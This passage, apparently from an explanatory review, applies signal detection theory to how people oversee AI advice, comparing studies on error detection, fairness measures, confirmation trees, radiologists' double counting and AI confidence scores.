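Each description is easy to convert into the other if the doctor's evidence is independent of the AI's. The doctor is then equally sensitive to pneumonia and to the AI's errors. The criterion for reporting an error is c(silence) after a negative reading and −c(alert) after a positive one. The average criteria in the dot experiments therefore give a criterion for errors of about 0.57, roughly half the ideal value. A person who shifts their criterion too little in response to an aid is too ready to report that the aid is wrong.

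Counting only detected errors can make an operator look like a better overseer than they are. An operator with d' = 2 and the criteria from those experiments catches more of the aid's errors than an ideal operator would, but more than half of that operator's interventions overrule a correct answer. In a yes-or-no task, wrongly overruling the AI creates an error where there was none. A liberal criterion is easier to defend if reporting an error only triggers a second check.

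Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat error detection as one of three forms of effective oversight. Handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails, is less demanding than error detection. Synergy is the most demanding of the three, because the overseer must correct errors and also leave sound outputs alone.

### Unfair outputs

Langer and colleagues extend signal detection theory to unfair outputs, which an overseer can also detect or miss. But an analyst can't count hits until someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Hellman describes two prominent types of measure in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). One requires a system's scores to be equally accurate for different groups, and the other requires equal false positive rates.

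A system can satisfy one standard and violate the other. Suppose a system predicts rearrest for two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In the first group, 500 people will be rearrested, and the system flags 500, 400 of them correctly. In the second, 200 will be rearrested, and it flags 200, 160 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the flags are right, but the system wrongly flags 20% of the people in the first group who will not be rearrested and only 5% of those in the second. An overseer who lets the system continue makes a correct rejection under the standard that compares how often flags are right, and a miss under the standard that compares how often people who will not be rearrested are flagged.

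*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses hiring as an example to raise the question of whether an organisation's overseers can choose their own interpretation of fairness or are bound by the one the system's provider adopted. It also points out that the answer accepted as correct may drift over time. An overseer's measured sensitivity could then change even if the overseer's behaviour did not.

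Unfairness between groups is also hard to see in a single decision, so Gaube and colleagues assign the task of detecting it to people who monitor results over days or weeks. In the rearrest example, the overseer can learn almost nothing from one case about the gap between 5% and 20%. With 20 people in each group who were not rearrested, the expected gap is about 1.5 times its standard error, and with 100 it is about 3.3 times. An overseer who made ideal use of the records would have roughly those values of d' for this kind of unfairness, but only after learning who was rearrested. Because the overseer is now judging batches of decisions, a d' for detecting unfair batches is not comparable with one for detecting inaccurate individual outputs.

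### Advice or independent judgment

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used the oversight approach to reanalyse ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The researchers compared two ways of using AI. In the first, the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. In the second, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the AI judge the case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

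The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of the gain comes from additional human work. Berger and colleagues simulated the tree by combining the recorded judgments of people who had no AI advice. A real tiebreaker might judge a case differently if they knew that the AI and a colleague had disagreed.

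Let h be a person's accuracy and a the AI's, and let H and F be the rates at which people switch to correct and incorrect advice that contradicts their first answer. If errors are independent, Berger and colleagues' formulas are

accuracy of the tree = h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

accuracy with advice = h·a + h·(1 − a)·(1 − F) + (1 − h)·a·H.

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right initially. The other two cover disagreements, where the result depends on the second person's accuracy in the tree and on how well the first person judges advice in the adviser arrangement. Across the datasets, people switched to correct advice only 34% of the time and to incorrect advice 20% of the time. At those rates, a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 77% of the time would reach 75% accuracy with advice and 81% in the tree.

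The tiebreaker was right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right, but in only 47% when the AI was wrong. The two figures would be equal if errors were independent, so people evidently tend to struggle with the same cases as the AI. This weakens the case for the tree. By these averages, the tiebreaker was right in about 62% of all disagreements, the same as the AI. Letting the AI settle every disagreement would therefore have worked about as well without a second person, although it would have given up human control. However, the averages combine very different tasks. In datasets where people with advice did better than the AI alone, the tree did better still.

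Berger and colleagues follow Langer and colleagues' approach but reverse the labels. Their signal is correct advice, and a hit is accepting it, so a positive c means that people tend to reject advice. The average hit rate of 34% and false-alarm rate of 20% correspond to a d' of 0.43 and a c of +0.63. People were therefore poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to accept advice in general. If the signal were an AI error instead, d' would be the same, but the same tendency to reject advice would give a c of −0.63.

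These figures cover only disagreements. To include every case, Berger and colleagues assume that people never abandon an answer the AI shares. People then rejected about 45% of the AI's incorrect answers and 18% of its correct ones. Treating an error as the signal gives a d' of 0.8 and a c of +0.52. The same people now look cautious about reporting errors, because the calculation includes all the cases where they agreed with the AI from the start. Comparing a c from one kind of analysis with a c from the other would reverse the conclusion.

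### When the AI has read the same X-ray

People may use advice badly because they misjudge how much it adds to what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this with professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they had contextual information, which the AI did not have. Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

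In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring said that the experiment involved more than 225 radiologists and that the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them. When given the AI's predictions, the radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident, especially that a case was negative, but when the AI was uncertain, they were less accurate than they were without it.

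Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Treating correlated sources as independent counts the shared evidence twice.

An example with invented numbers shows why uncertain predictions are the dangerous ones. Suppose that 5% of patients have a disease and that the AI puts one patient's probability at 50%. Although this sounds noncommittal, it multiplies the odds of disease by 19. The radiologist's own reading multiplies them by 3, which would give a probability of 14% without the AI. Treating the two as independent raises it to 75%. If the sources are equally sensitive and their correlation is 0.5, the correct figure is 44%. Double counting has moved the patient across the 50% line. Had the AI been almost certain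 in either direction, the same mistake would rarely have changed the decision. (The example leaves out underweighting, which pulls the estimate the other way.)

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. Their recommendation goes further than that of Berger and colleagues, who would still have people judge every case. As another remedy, Moehring suggests training AI systems to concentrate on information that people do not already use. Such a system might be less accurate alone but more useful as an aid.

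### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

An AI's accuracy is also a poor guide to its usefulness if some systems are better than others at indicating when they are wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) call this ability metacognitive sensitivity and distinguish it from calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. An AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to accept.

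The paper's model treats the AI's correct answers as signals and its incorrect ones as noise. On a log-odds scale, the AI's confidence is normally distributed for both correct and incorrect answers, with equal variance, and d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The letter c, which usually denotes the criterion in signal detection theory, denotes confidence here, and the model has no criterion in the usual sense. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one.

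An ideal person follows the AI whenever its confidence makes it more likely to be right than they are. With h and a again for the two accuracies, the person's accuracy after advice is

h·[a·Φ(r) + (1 − a)·Φ(r + d)] + a·[1 − Φ(r)],

where r = [logit(h) − logit(a)]/d − d/2, and logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)].

Here Φ(r) is the share of the AI's correct answers that fall below the switching point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its incorrect answers that fall below it. The first term therefore covers the cases the person decides, and the second covers the correct answers the person accepts from the AI.

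Li and Steyvers tested the model with 110 people, who watched moving dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. After giving an answer and a confidence rating, each person saw the answer and confidence of one of five AI assistants and could revise their own. Each participant completed 100 trials, with feedback after each. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to each group's unaided accuracy.

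| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was the least accurate, but people did significantly better with it than with the AIs in the first three rows. It was right on 55% of trials, and its confidence nearly always indicated when it was wrong. A person who could identify its errors perfectly and answer 57% of those trials correctly would be right on 81% of all trials. People could not have identified the first AI's errors this way, because its confidence was uninformative.

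People seem to have come close to the ideal performance given by the formula, which is unusual in this field. But the formula assumes that a person is equally confident on every trial. People find some trials easier than others, and an ideal person would use this to decide when to follow the AI, so the best possible performance is higher than the formula gives.

The advantage of a less accurate AI may also be rare in practice. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of language models on a reading test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity. Some variants had low accuracy and high sensitivity, but an organisation that picked the most accurate variant would often get good sensitivity as well. The theoretical model also predicts no advantage for a less accurate AI when the person's accuracy is close to zero, because the person should then always follow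 the AI.

### Equal performance with different criteria

The way a system offers help can affect decisions even if accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words that included misleading clues. Each person did ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without it. A control group had no AI. Three groups received yes-or-no recommendations. One of these received only the recommendation, another also received an explanation, and the third also received tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had hypothesis-driven support, which let them explore the evidence but gave no recommendation. GPT-4 produced the AI outputs in advance, and they were 70% accurate.

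Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criteria did. In this study, the signal is a theme in the puzzle, so a negative c means that a person is quick to report a theme, whereas for Berger and colleagues it means that a person is quick to accept the AI's advice. The estimated baseline criterion was 1.16, which is very cautious. Compared with the control group, the criterion was 0.19 lower with recommendations alone, 0.34 lower with explanations and 0.21 lower with exploration tools. The 0.09 decrease with hypothesis-driven support was not significant.

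Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. For a person with d' = 1, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the hit rate from 25% to 37% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 9%. In their example of a forensic analyst looking for suspects, the extra false alarms could be false accusations. But a lower criterion may well be an improvement when the baseline is so cautious. If half of the puzzles contained the theme, this person's accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%.

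An average criterion also combines trials where the AI reported a theme with trials where it did not. Under the ideal rule, people should use different criteria in the two cases, so the average can shift just because the AI reports themes more or less often. Showing that recommendations distort judgment would require comparing both criteria with their ideal values. The advantage of hypothesis-driven support is also uncertain, because the estimates for it and for recommendations alone differ by only 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06. Decisions also took longer with hypothesis-driven support, at 48.5 seconds each compared with 28.9.

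Benk and Miller found that people with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity but similar criteria, and concluded that expertise does not protect against the shift. Their participants were lay people, so this is weak evidence about professional analysts.

### What carries over from alerts

The underuse of good aids is the finding that carries over most clearly to AI advice. In another experiment that Moehring described, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode it even at 95%, and when the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. The researchers attribute this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists mainly undervalued the AI. Both groups would show the same sluggish shift in criterion, so researchers can't tell from the shift alone which remedy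 is needed.

The ideal rule for alerts extends to confidence scores. Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability q of a signal, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the operator's evidence is independent. The operator should act if the likelihood ratio of their own evidence is at least (1 − q)/q. This threshold is 0.05 when q is 95% and 0.67 when q is 60%. A yes-or-no alert is the special case in which q can take only two values.

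Whether people use the additional information is less predictable. They seemed to ignore it in Bartlett and McCarley's two-colour task, but clearly benefited from it in Li and Steyvers's. Li and Steyvers's participants rated their own confidence first, on the same scale as the AI's, which may have made comparison easier. The AIs in that study also differed greatly in how informative their confidence was, which may also have contributed. These experiments did not directly test either explanation.

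Explanations fit the alarm models less well, because they can change the evidence a person considers. Berger and colleagues examined 16 conditions in which an AI explained its advice. The explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad or make them more willing to accept it. The confirmation tree was more accurate in 11 of these conditions and less accurate in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

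An explanation could affect either sensitivity or the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which shares its title with Li and Steyvers's paper but uses language models as the overseers, describes both possibilities. A long record of the steps behind a recommendation might look rigorous and make errors harder to detect, lowering d'. Or each additional step might give the overseer something to doubt, shifting the criterion. Here the signal is a flawed recommendation, and a more negative c means that the overseer is more willing to reject recommendations, the opposite of Berger and colleagues' convention. Results from language models would still need testing on people.

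Some experiments on oversight cannot separate sensitivity from response bias. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts revised scores given to student work. Every score was wrong, and each was labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the label was AI than if it was human. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The experts may have been worse at noticing harsh scores from an AI or more reluctant to correct them. Because the experiment included no correct scores, it has no false alarm rate that could distinguish these explanations.

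With more than two options, a person can correctly detect an error (a hit) and still make a wrong decision, which is impossible in a yes-or-no task. A doctor who rightly rejects one of four diagnoses, for example, still has to choose among the other three. Agreement between a person and an AI is also stronger evidence that their answer is right. If each is right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, their shared answer is right 60% of the time when there are two options. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, it is right 82% of the time, because two independent errors seldom coincide. A rule for weighing agreement that works for two-option alerts would therefore give agreement too little weight when there are more options.

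Systems that write free text differ even more from the alarms these models describe. Moehring points out that researchers have no natural Bayesian benchmark for how people should use generative AI. A long answer can contain several errors of different importance, so an analyst would also have to decide what counts as one output before calculating an overseer's hit rate.
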